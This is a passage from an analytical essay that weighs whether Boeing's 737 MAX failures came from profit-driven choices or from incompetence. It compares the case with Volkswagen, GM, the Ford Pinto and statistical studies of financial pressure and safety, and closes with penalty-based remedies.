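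Boeing has a better defence than the minutes suggest. In the software, MCAS was part of the speed trim system, as the House committee accepts. Boeing wrote to the committee in September 2020 that its employees had told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and had called it new. The committee agrees that some of Boeing's documents did this. No senior manager attended the 2013 meeting. MCAS was then still a weak system for an extreme manoeuvre, so nobody there was hiding the version involved in the later crashes.

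However, according to the minutes, Boeing chose the description to avoid extra work, not to describe MCAS more accurately. The plan seems to have worked. The transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that FAA engineers therefore did not discuss it with Boeing in detail.

The minutes are strong evidence that commercial motives led employees to shape what regulators heard. An innocent team might have picked the same label, but it probably would not have recorded that the purpose was to limit certification and training. There is almost no evidence in the minutes that anyone accepted a known danger, because people who thought MCAS was harmless would have had just as much reason to want less certification and training.

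### The morning of 30 March 2016

According to the House committee's timeline, Teal and Leverkuhn approved the stronger version of MCAS at 8:00 that morning. At 11:16 Forkner, the chief technical pilot, emailed an FAA official to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight manual and the training material. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

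If the two events were connected, Boeing gave MCAS more power and hid it from pilots within a few hours. The committee looked for a connection and found none. Leverkuhn said he had not known that Forkner was making the request. Teal answered "I don't recall" to four questions about it. Both men thought somebody should have told Forkner's team about the redesign, but neither was certain anyone had. The committee could not interview Forkner. *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a presentation by his defence lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin, states that he did not learn about the change and that the FAA knew of it.

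The coincidence is less striking than it looks. Two unrelated events in a working year of 250 days have a 1 in 250 chance of falling on the same day. But investigators who build a long timeline can compare many pairs of events, and people would hear only about a pair that matched. If 20 pairs would have looked suspicious had they matched, the chance of at least one accidental match is 1 − (249/250)²⁰, or about 8 percent.

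The slides from the redesign meeting are better evidence against a plot. They included an "FAA Communication Plan" for FAA and Boeing pilots to try the new software in a simulator around 13 June and in the air around 11 July. Boeing is unlikely to have planned to demonstrate the redesign to the FAA if it was trying to hide it. Boeing also says that FAA staff saw the expanded system working during flight tests, though the staff who approved pilot training were evidently not among them.

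So the timing was probably an accident, but the request fits the incentive explanation fairly well. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, later told Congress that the company wanted to give pilots only information useful for flying the aircraft, which is a reasonable principle for a manual. But Forkner and a colleague had thought MCAS worth two slides in a 2014 training presentation for Southwest Airlines, and Forkner had since worked hard to protect Level B training.

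Incompetence explains why Forkner's inaccurate description of MCAS went uncorrected. The description was roughly true of the old version but false of the one his superiors had just approved. In a company with good communication, someone would have noticed the error and corrected it with the FAA.

### The warning light that did not work

The "AOA Disagree" alert should appear when the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on new 737s since 2006. On the MAX, the alert worked only if the aircraft had an optional angle-of-attack dial, which more than 80 percent of MAXs, including the Lion Air aircraft, lacked.

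The House committee traces the error through Boeing's dealings with its software supplier, Rockwell Collins:

1. In January 2014 Boeing's requirements linked the alert to the optional dial. In November Boeing reversed this, and in early 2015 the supplier delivered software without the link.
2. In May 2015 Boeing reported a separate fault. The alert could appear at the same time as a flag for invalid sensor data, which would have made it meaningless.
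3. In July the supplier fixed this by making the software check for the dial before showing the alert. That restored the link.
4. Boeing's testers confirmed that the reported fault had gone and accepted the software.

There is no sign of a motive here. The link did not obviously save Boeing money, and the company had asked the supplier to remove it. The testers checked the supplier's repair but missed the fault it introduced, which is a common kind of incompetence in software.

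In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, Boeing discovered the mistake. An internal review decided that the missing alert did not affect safety, and an authorized representative agreed that the repair could wait. Boeing postponed the repair until 2020, when it planned to update the software for a larger version of the aircraft. In October an employee still wanted to send pilots a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague suggested a more routine notice to airlines instead, which Boeing drafted but never sent. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working and included a picture of it. By the time of the first crash, about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert.

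Boeing says that the alert only gave pilots supplementary information and that its senior leaders did not know about the problem until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA also considered the alert inessential to safety, so the Boeing engineers who reviewed it probably believed this too. This is a fair defence of delaying the repair, but not of failing to tell anyone about the fault. The FAA's acting head told the committee that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the design the agency had approved. Boeing therefore kept delivering aircraft that it knew did not match the approved design, with manuals it knew were wrong.

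From August 2017 on, the culpable reading fits better, at least for the charge that Boeing knowingly broke the rules. It is harder to say that Boeing did it for money, because the notice already existed and sending it would have cost almost nothing. Avoiding embarrassment seems a more likely motive than saving money, and simple neglect is also possible. The repair took so long at least partly because Boeing did not prioritize it, since the company sent the supplier corrected requirements 16 days after the Lion Air crash. In May 2019 Boeing publicly blamed the supplier's software for the link, although its own staff had tested and accepted the software.

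### Mark Forkner's messages and his acquittal

Forkner was the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged after the crashes. *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a *Seattle Times* report republished by AviationPros, explains that he was neither a test pilot nor an engineer. He had to make sure simulators behaved like the aircraft, and he recommended to the FAA what pilots should learn and what the manuals should contain.

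In November 2016, Mark Forkner told his deputy, Patrik Gustavsson, that he had been surprised in the simulator by what looked like MCAS activating at low speed. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote. In other private messages, he described pressing Lion Air to drop its request for full simulator training and called the airline's officials idiots for asking.

The word "unknowingly" is good evidence that he did not know about low-speed activation before that day, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to pretend. If he had deliberately hidden the redesign from the FAA in March, low-speed activation should not have surprised him in November. His surprise also makes it more likely that the timing on 30 March was a coincidence.

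The criminal case against the 737 MAX's former chief technical pilot was mainly about what he did after the message. In January 2017, two months later, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from its table of differences between the MAX and the previous 737. If he knew about the redesign by then, he was deceiving the agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* announced charges that he had deceived the FAA group responsible for assessing pilot training. FlightGlobal reported six counts, of which four, all for wire fraud, went to trial.

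David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer and the main prosecution witness, testified that Forkner phoned him some time after the simulator incident to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speed, and that he told Forkner it did. Stacey Klein, who dealt with Forkner for the FAA, said that he "lied", testifying that he never told her MCAS worked at low speed and kept assuring her that pilots would never encounter it.

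Forkner's lawyers replied that nobody had produced an email, text or note of the phone call. They also showed that Boeing's engineers had kept sending his group a document that described the old MCAS. Their only witness, the Boeing test pilot and engineer Barry St. Germain, said Forkner had reported the simulator incident as a malfunction. St. Germain had investigated it and had the simulator fixed. He testified that the real MCAS could not have activated in the flight condition Forkner was simulating.

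If that is right, Forkner came across the truth by accident, when a faulty simulator showed him something that resembled the new MCAS. Once the fault turned out to be in the simulator, he could go back to believing that MCAS was still the old version. The story is odd but believable, especially in a company whose documents were out of date.

The jury acquitted Forkner on all counts on 23 March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours (Koenig, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). An acquittal requires only reasonable doubt, so it doesn't establish that he told the truth. A juror who thought it 70 percent likely that he knew about the redesign would still have had to acquit him.

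The verdict is even weaker evidence about Boeing as a whole. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, told the *Seattle Times* that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but agreed with the jury and called him a scapegoat. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissing the separate fraud charge against Boeing, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas pointed out that Forkner had defended himself mainly by blaming a wider failure of the company's culture. His acquittal therefore did not suggest that Boeing was innocent.

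The innocent reading of Forkner's dealings with the FAA over the redesign fits the evidence better for the period before November 2016. The evidence is close to even for the months after that. Loffing gave sworn testimony about the call, but there was no record of the call, and he had some interest in showing that Boeing's engineers had kept Forkner informed. Even on the prosecution's account, Forkner knew only that MCAS worked over a wider range of speeds, not that a broken sensor could make it crash an aircraft.

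His treatment of Lion Air is easier to judge. The airline wanted more training for its pilots, and he talked it out of the idea. According to AviationPros, his messages from that time showed that he felt intense pressure to cut costs. Simulator sessions probably would not have covered an MCAS failure, since so few people knew one was possible. Even so, commercial pressure was working directly against safety training. Once the jury doubted that he had lied, his motive no longer mattered, so the trial never explored the instruction from Boeing's management to keep training to a minimum.

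### The months between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA could no longer claim to be unaware of the danger. The FAA's emergency directive of 7 November 2018 warned of "possible impact with terrain".

Neither the directive nor Boeing's bulletin of the day before named MCAS. An FAA manager had removed the name from a draft. Stephen Dickson, who later ran the agency, said an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It required no training on MCAS, and its long list of possible symptoms would not have helped a crew recognise the fault.

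Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information. On 27 November, at a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union, a Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and said that a fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Even assuming that the directive would enable 99 pilots in 100 to respond correctly, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, based on 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019.

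The House committee translates the estimate into one fatal crash every two years. This makes the decision look almost insane, but the figure is an average for a fleet more than ten times larger than the one in service. A rough calculation gives the risk that the FAA would have thought it was accepting until July:

- 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years make 144,000 aircraft-years. With 15 crashes, that is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years.
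- About 350 aircraft flying for seven months make roughly 200 aircraft-years.
- 200 ÷ 9,600 is about 0.02, or a 2 percent chance of another crash before the fix.

The best case for the innocent reading is that officials believed they were accepting a small risk for a few months while Boeing finished the repair. A 2 percent chance of losing an airliner is still enormous by the standards of commercial aviation, but accepting it is not the same as expecting a crash.

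The estimate depended on the assumption about pilots, which had little support. By December 2018, MCAS had misfired on two flights, and one of them had crashed. In Boeing's simulator test six years earlier, one of the two pilots had been too slow. These are tiny samples, and the directive should have improved the odds. But if one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 20 percent. If half failed, the FAA should have expected about one crash before the fix was ready. This criticism does not depend on hindsight, because Boeing already knew what had happened on both flights and had the simulator result, which the FAA apparently lacked.

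Boeing also had a strong financial reason to carry on. Between the two crashes it delivered nearly 150 more MAXs, which would be worth about $2 billion in profit by Moody's per-aircraft estimate. On 30 January 2019 it wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals remained valid.

The FAA is a useful comparison because it made no money from these deliveries. Its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, said he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate. He defended keeping the MAX flying by saying that pilots are part of the system. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". If people with no profit at stake could believe this, people at Boeing could have too. The comparison is imperfect, because the FAA relied on Boeing for information and the committee accuses it of being too close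 to the company. The agency also refused to tell the committee who had known about the estimate.

Overconfidence seems the better explanation for the FAA. The argument that Boeing was culpable is more persuasive here than for any of its decisions about the aircraft's design. The company knew that MCAS had contributed to 189 deaths, had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly, and kept delivering aircraft before it had a fix. Its managers probably did not expect another crash, and they had strong selfish reasons to fear one. At the meeting with the American Airlines pilots, the Boeing official said that the only thing worse than such a tragedy would be another one. The fix was still not ready when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed fifteen weeks later.

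## What other companies and public bodies show

Boeing's documents can show what happened at Boeing, but not whether the 737 MAX is typical. Scandals at other companies give some idea of what deliberate wrongdoing and ordinary confusion look like in company records. Statistical studies can test whether accidents become more common when organisations are short of money or chasing a target, which no single case can do.

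### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In about 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market. They soon realised that it could not satisfy both their customers and strict new US limits on emissions. So they planned software that detected the standard emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during it. *United States v. Volkswagen*, the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the prosecution, counts about 590,000 cars sold in the United States with this software and dates the deception from May 2006 to November 2015.

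In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the charges included obstruction of justice for destroying documents about the scheme.

Incompetence can't explain Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Software that detects an emissions test in order to cheat on it has no innocent use, and people rarely destroy documents they consider harmless. MCAS, by contrast, had a legitimate purpose, and Boeing's engineers discussed its faults openly with each other. The closest parallel at Boeing is the 2013 agreement not to present MCAS to outsiders as new. Employees at both companies shaped what regulators heard because the truth would have made a competitive product harder to sell.

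However, Volkswagen's employees could hope that nobody would find out. Extra exhaust fumes harm a whole population, and no doctor can trace a particular death to a particular car, but a flaw that brings down an airliner leads to an investigation within hours. The argument that a profit-seeking company would not harm itself is therefore much weaker for Volkswagen than for Boeing. The case shows that a large, technically skilled company will knowingly break the law to compete, but not whether such a company would knowingly accept a serious risk of a crash.

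### General Motors and the ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. If a driver's knee or a heavy key ring knocked it out of the "run" position, the engine stalled and the air bags stopped working. GM waited until February 2014 to recall 2.6 million cars, although many employees had known about problems with the switch for more than a decade.

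Anton Valukas told senators that GM had asked him in March 2014 to find out why its ignition switch recall had taken so long (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, and his team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He blamed the delay on a pattern of incompetence and neglect, not a cover-up.

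Much of what Valukas found at GM resembles the incompetence explanation of the MAX. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes a company whose employees worked in "silos" and did not share information. In November 2004 engineers took possible solutions to two committees, and neither acted. Employees used the term "GM nod" for meetings where everyone agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. This test was of little use, as were Boeing's simulator tests, which did not include a failed sensor.

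The best evidence of incompetence is that outsiders found the cause before GM did. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash, found five complaints about stalling in a government database and a bulletin about the ignition switch that GM had sent to its dealers. He worked out that the ignition had slipped before the crash and disabled the air bags. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), researchers from Indiana University made the same connection in 2007. GM had an electronic copy of Young's report that year, but no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014.

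Critics do not accept that this was only confusion. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, call it "an elaborate cover-up" and attribute at least 100 deaths to the switch, compared with the 13 that GM had acknowledged in 2014. They have some grounds for suspicion. Valukas was chairman of a law firm that GM used as outside counsel, and GM paid for his report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation*. A finding of incompetence is also safer for a company than a finding of fraud. In addition, an engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, which misled colleagues who later compared older and newer cars.

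GM's lawyers, however, failed to heed warnings that the company could be liable for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's losses. An amoral calculator would have paid close attention to them. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the recalls, one senator said that GM's workers were the victims of "outrageously incompetent management", and on this point the evidence supports the senator more than the critics.

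The role of cost is less clear. Valukas described heavy pressure to keep costs down. He also found that GM staff had treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, not safety, which made it acceptable to consider the price of a repair. If so, staff first misclassified the problem, and that mistake allowed cost to influence the decision. But employees were also reluctant to put safety concerns in writing, so the absence of a memo trading lives for money is weaker evidence that nobody made that trade than it would be at a company where people wrote freely.

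### The Ford Pinto memo

The most famous memo of that kind came from Ford. The Pinto, a small car that Ford launched in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* publicised a Ford document that compared the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks:

- The benefit was avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, or about $49.5 million.
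- The cost was $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million.

Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, who were considering a rule about fuel leaks when cars roll over, as the law professor Gary Schwartz explained in a 1991 *Rutgers Law Review* article. He was rebutting the popular account, in which Ford did this calculation for the Pinto and decided that it was cheaper to let customers burn and pay their families. The 12.5 million vehicles were the cars and light trucks sold by the whole industry, and the memo did not deal with rear-end collisions. The value of $200,000 for a life came from the regulators and represented the loss to society, not what Ford expected to pay in court.

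Schwartz also found 27 deaths from fires in Pintos struck from behind, while *Mother Jones* had claimed at least 500. A columnist at WardsAuto, a trade publication, corrected his reference to exploding Pintos after a Ford manager pointed him to Schwartz's article.

Like the phrase "acceptable risk" on NASA's booster charts, the memo sounded like a confession mainly to people who did not know its purpose. Correcting that misreading does not clear Ford. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a burned Pinto, citing evidence that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness and that changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank much safer. An Indiana jury had acquitted the company of reckless homicide in 1980. Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote that year that one of the charges against Ford was undue haste to sell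 a car weighing less than 2,000 pounds and costing less than $2,000. Engineers had to fit every safety feature within those limits, much as Boeing's engineers had to work within its promise of no simulator training.

All three cases are well known because they became scandals, and people look hardest for wrongdoing where they already suspect it. Anyone who judged industry by its scandals would probably overestimate how often companies do wrong deliberately. Statistical studies avoid this problem by including little-known companies.

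### Do companies have more accidents when money is short?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She used the margin from the year before, because an accident costs money and would reduce profits in the same year. Her model looks like this:

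expected accidents = number of flights × exp(*b* × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience and whether it flew in Alaska, where flying was unusually dangerous. If *b* is negative, more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. Rose estimated *b* at about −0.97, so raising the margin by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation, a measure of how much margins varied) reduced accidents by 7.4 percent. For a typical airline in the 1980s, the accident rate would fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

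This correlation could support either explanation. Airlines in financial trouble may cut back on maintenance and training, or some airlines may have bad managers whose incompetence causes both losses and crashes. Rose tested the second possibility by comparing each airline with itself in other years. If permanently bad managers were responsible, the correlation should have mostly disappeared, but it became stronger and was estimated more precisely. This is evidence against the incompetence explanation, although the test can't rule out that some airlines hired worse managers partway through the period. Few other studies have tested that explanation directly on a large scale.

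Rose's study is weaker evidence about Boeing than it first appears. Her basic estimate falls just short of statistical significance because accidents are so rare, and she found no clear effect among the largest airlines. She suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily or because the FAA watches them more closely.

A more optimistic view is that good management produces both safety and profit. The MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) gives the example of Paul O'Neill, who took over the aluminium company Alcoa and set a goal of zero injuries at all 342 of its facilities. To eliminate injuries, managers had to understand and control the manufacturing process much better. Costs fell and quality rose, and six years later Alcoa's revenues had tripled. But this is a single case, chosen after its success was known, and O'Neill presumably did many other things that affected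 revenue. It also shows that a profit-seeking company can leave profitable safety improvements undone for years until someone insists on them.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used much more data than Rose had, because injuries at work are far more common than air accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies, covering about 25,000 workplaces. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6 percent higher. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, so injuries were probably not causing the debt.

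Companies with more debt may still differ from others in ways the records don't show, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this correlation as strong evidence of cause. So they also looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
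- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets seized up, which hurt companies with a lot of debt due for repayment.
- The oil price rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. Oil companies had more cash to spend on their other businesses, where the oil price should not have affected safety directly.

Each test compared workplaces affected by the event with similar unaffected ones, before and after it. Across the three tests, injuries generally fell when companies received cash and rose when they lost it. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8 to 12 percent. A tax holiday doesn't make managers more skilful, so incompetence is a poor explanation for this pattern. The oil test is the weakest of the three because it uses 150 workplaces belonging to only 19 companies.

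*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries rise after companies break a condition of their loans, which gives lenders more power over them. It attributes the rise to cost-cutting that the lenders impose. Here, too, lenders can demand savings without knowing about the danger they create.

But a shortage of money doesn't explain Boeing's failures, since the company could afford huge share buybacks. Boeing was short of time, and these studies contain little about time pressure.

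### Are companies near a target, or in a boom, more dangerous?

Stock-market analysts publish forecasts of what a company will earn, and its share price often falls if it earns less. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used injury records from the US workplace safety regulator and found that companies that met or just beat these forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The difference was about 12 percent, according to Magelssen (2017), who wrote about the study for one of the researchers' universities.

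General incompetence does not predict this pattern. If bad management caused the injuries, the companies that missed their forecasts should have had the worst records. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier employee workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which suggest how companies had met their forecasts. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the Cost of Doing Business at Some Companies* gives training and preventive maintenance as examples of what companies cut.

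The effect was weaker where unions were stronger and where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more, so managers seem to respond to the cost of an injury. The main weakness of this evidence is that companies were not randomly assigned to narrowly meet their forecasts. A rush of orders might bring a company up to its forecast and also overwork its staff, even if no manager was thinking about the share price.

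Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found something similar when he compared the profits of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 with their goals, which he inferred from their recent performance. BYU reports that an accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent an airline's results differed from its goal, in either direction, so accidents were most likely when airlines were close to their goals. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that accidents fall steadily as profits rise, although the two studies cover different periods and Madsen's includes many more airlines. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target. If he is right, the pattern is consistent with people yielding to pressure without noticing.

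*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) may be the study most relevant to Boeing. It examines how safety at US metal mines changed with world metal prices. A higher price gives a mine more money to spend on safety, but also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. The study found that price rises substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules, so the second effect was generally stronger. When a mine received more cash without a better price for its own metal, injuries fell.

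A company can be rich and still be under dangerous production pressure. Boeing was closer to a mine in a boom than to an airline near bankruptcy, because every month of delay to the MAX would have postponed so much profit. Giving Boeing more money would not have made the delay any less expensive.

These averages are weak evidence about the cause of any one accident. Suppose pressure to meet forecasts explains the whole 12 percent difference that Caskey and Ozel found. Then out of every 112 injuries at those companies, 100 would have happened anyway and pressure would have caused the other 12, or about 11 percent. Pressure would have to more than double the number of accidents before it became the more likely cause of any particular one. The pressure on the MAX programme may have been far stronger than the pressure in these studies, but the evidence for that has to come from Boeing's own records.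 The studies also mostly measured injuries to workers, which managers see within months. A design flaw can stay hidden for years, so pressure might affect design more than these studies suggest, but none of them measured that.

### The trouble with counting recalls

Product recalls are closer to what went wrong at Boeing, since a recall usually means a company sold something dangerous. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether money was the cause, they used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls at companies with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began.

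Unfortunately, a recall requires both a defect and a decision:

probability of a recall = probability of a defect × probability that the company recalls it

Suppose one company makes 10 defective products and recalls nine, while another makes 20 and recalls eight. The second company is twice as dangerous, but it looks slightly safer in recall data. GM's defective ignition switch would not have counted as a failure in that data before February 2014, when GM began recalling it.

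The American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024) shows that companies' decisions to recall products can change even when the products don't. Some American states passed laws that make it harder for shareholders to sue managers on the company's behalf, and companies under these laws became less likely to recall products. The laws did not make the products safer, so managers apparently became less willing to admit to defects. This may strengthen Kini and colleagues' result, because recalls are expensive and companies with heavy debts have more reason to avoid them, yet they still had more recalls.

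Researchers have also linked product recalls to chief executives' stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, so it gains value if the share price rises and at worst becomes worthless if the price falls. Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, describes a study by Adam Wowak and two colleagues at the University of Notre Dame. They followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. Companies that gave a larger share of the chief executive's pay in options over two years were more likely to have a recall in the following year. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes the finding that raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay made a recall 35 percent more likely, so a 10 percent chance, for example, would become 13.5 percent.

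The link was strongest for new chief executives and almost absent for founders, perhaps because founders cared about their companies for other reasons. The study can't fully separate the effect of the options from the reason for granting them, because a board that wants bold products may choose both a bold executive and a pay package to match. Its findings also apply poorly to the MAX's chief engineer, whose bonus was in restricted shares. The researchers did not test restricted shares but thought such shares probably gave executives more balanced incentives.

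More recent work has turned to what happens after a defect appears. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025) proposes that stock options lead chief executives to manage their company's image during a recall. If so, the public record of recalls is an even less reliable guide to how safe the products were.

Production pressure affects recalls too. In *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, Shah, Ball and Netessine studied car plants over seven years and found that those running beyond their normal capacity had more recalls for manufacturing faults. This supports Ed Pierson's warning about the overloaded 737 factory, but the researchers counted faults in assembly, not in design.

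### A stronger profit motive in nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) compared deaths among nursing home patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, before and after such a firm bought the home.

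Private equity owners also attract healthier patients, which makes their nursing homes look safer than they are. The researchers corrected for this mainly by using the distance to each home, which influences which home a patient enters but not how ill the patient is. After this correction, they found that private equity ownership increased deaths by 11 percent and reduced nurse staffing and compliance with care standards. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, an earlier version of the study, estimated the increase at 10 percent, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

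Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) points out that most American nursing homes are already businesses, so the researchers could compare private equity with ordinary for-profit owners. The result reflects a stronger profit motive, or perhaps more debt and a shorter time horizon, and doesn't show that non-profit homes are safer. It also applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Still, owners can see and control a reduction in nurses, so pure incompetence is an unlikely explanation. The owners may not have expected anyone to die, and neither they nor the families could easily tell which deaths the cuts caused.

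### Organisations without shareholders

If shareholders' demands were the main cause of safety failures, public bodies should break fewer safety rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this with two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, which apply to both public and private organisations. They used records for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and for more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) gives the results, and all of them went against the public bodies:

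| Type of violation | Public bodies compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9 percent more likely |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20 percent more likely |
| Health violations of the Safe Drinking Water Act | 14 percent more |
| Failure to monitor drinking water properly | 29 percent more likely |

Regulators also treated public bodies more gently. A public power plant or hospital that broke the Clean Air Act was 20 percent less likely to be fined than a private one, according to a summary on a London School of Economics blog.

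These figures refute the claim that only organisations with shareholders neglect safety rules. NASA, another counterexample, had no shareholders when it launched Challenger but did have a demanding schedule. But the study doesn't show that profit is harmless, because public bodies face financial pressures too. A town that needs a new water treatment plant has to raise bills or taxes, and voters may punish the officials who do it. Many private utilities can pass the cost of required equipment on to their customers with the regulator's approval, so in that respect a public utility may be under greater pressure to save money.

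Konisky and Teodoro explain their results mainly by incentives. Complying often costs public agencies more, and they can appeal to politicians when a regulator tries to punish them. Fines also change their behaviour less than they would a private firm's. In this explanation, private firms comply more because they want to protect their profits and face real penalties. So the study may be good evidence that incentives matter, even though it is evidence against blaming shareholders.

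Incompetence can also explain the figures. A small town may not be able to hire a specialist in water chemistry, and it could miss a test through ignorance as easily as to save money. The study measures how often organisations broke the rules, not what their employees knew, so it can't separate these causes. It also doesn't measure deaths, and its violations include missed water tests as well as contaminated supplies that make people ill.

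Private utilities are also an imperfect comparison for Boeing, because they usually have a local monopoly and an established technology, whereas Boeing was racing a rival to deliver a new product. A closer comparison would be a state-owned aircraft maker facing the same competitor, deadline and regulator, but no such company exists.

Konisky and Teodoro said that privatisation, which their results might seem to recommend, was not the only solution. Regulators could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply, which would make sense whether the agencies lacked the motive or the ability.

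## Remedies aimed at incentives: prosecution, liability and pay

If companies endanger people because it pays, governments can try to make it stop paying. Suppose breaking a safety rule earns a company a gain *G*, and the authorities have a probability *p* of catching it and imposing a penalty *F*. The threat deters a company that cares only about money when

*p* × *F* > *G*

The expected penalty for a crime is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. In *Battle for Our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2023) give the example of a $1 million fine that an offender has a one-in-1,000 chance of paying. The expected penalty is only $1,000, so any crime that gains the offender more than that is profitable. A government can make crime less profitable by raising the penalty, catching more offenders or reducing what they gain.

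### What would have deterred Boeing?

Before the crashes, Boeing's fines were small. In December 2015, three months before it made MCAS more powerful, Boeing settled with the FAA after several cases about quality control and manufacturing. It agreed to pay $12 million, with up to $24 million more deferred while it improved its compliance, according to a Delaware ruling on a shareholder suit over the crashes (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). Moody's estimated that Boeing made about $12 million in profit on each MAX.

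In January 2021 Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for deceiving the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors based the penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding full simulator training. Because the penalty equalled the gain, it could not deter a company that saw any chance of getting away with the deception. Boeing agreed to pay the same amount again in 2025, which brought the total to twice the gain. A penalty of that size deters only if the chance of paying it is above 50 percent. If the chance were 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $2.4 billion.

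The crashes cost Boeing far more than any fine. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a summary for law students, puts the cost at about $22.5 billion as of 2020, and the 2021 penalty adds about 1 percent to that. If the prospect of losing that much did not make Boeing careful, an extra 1 percent would hardly have done so.

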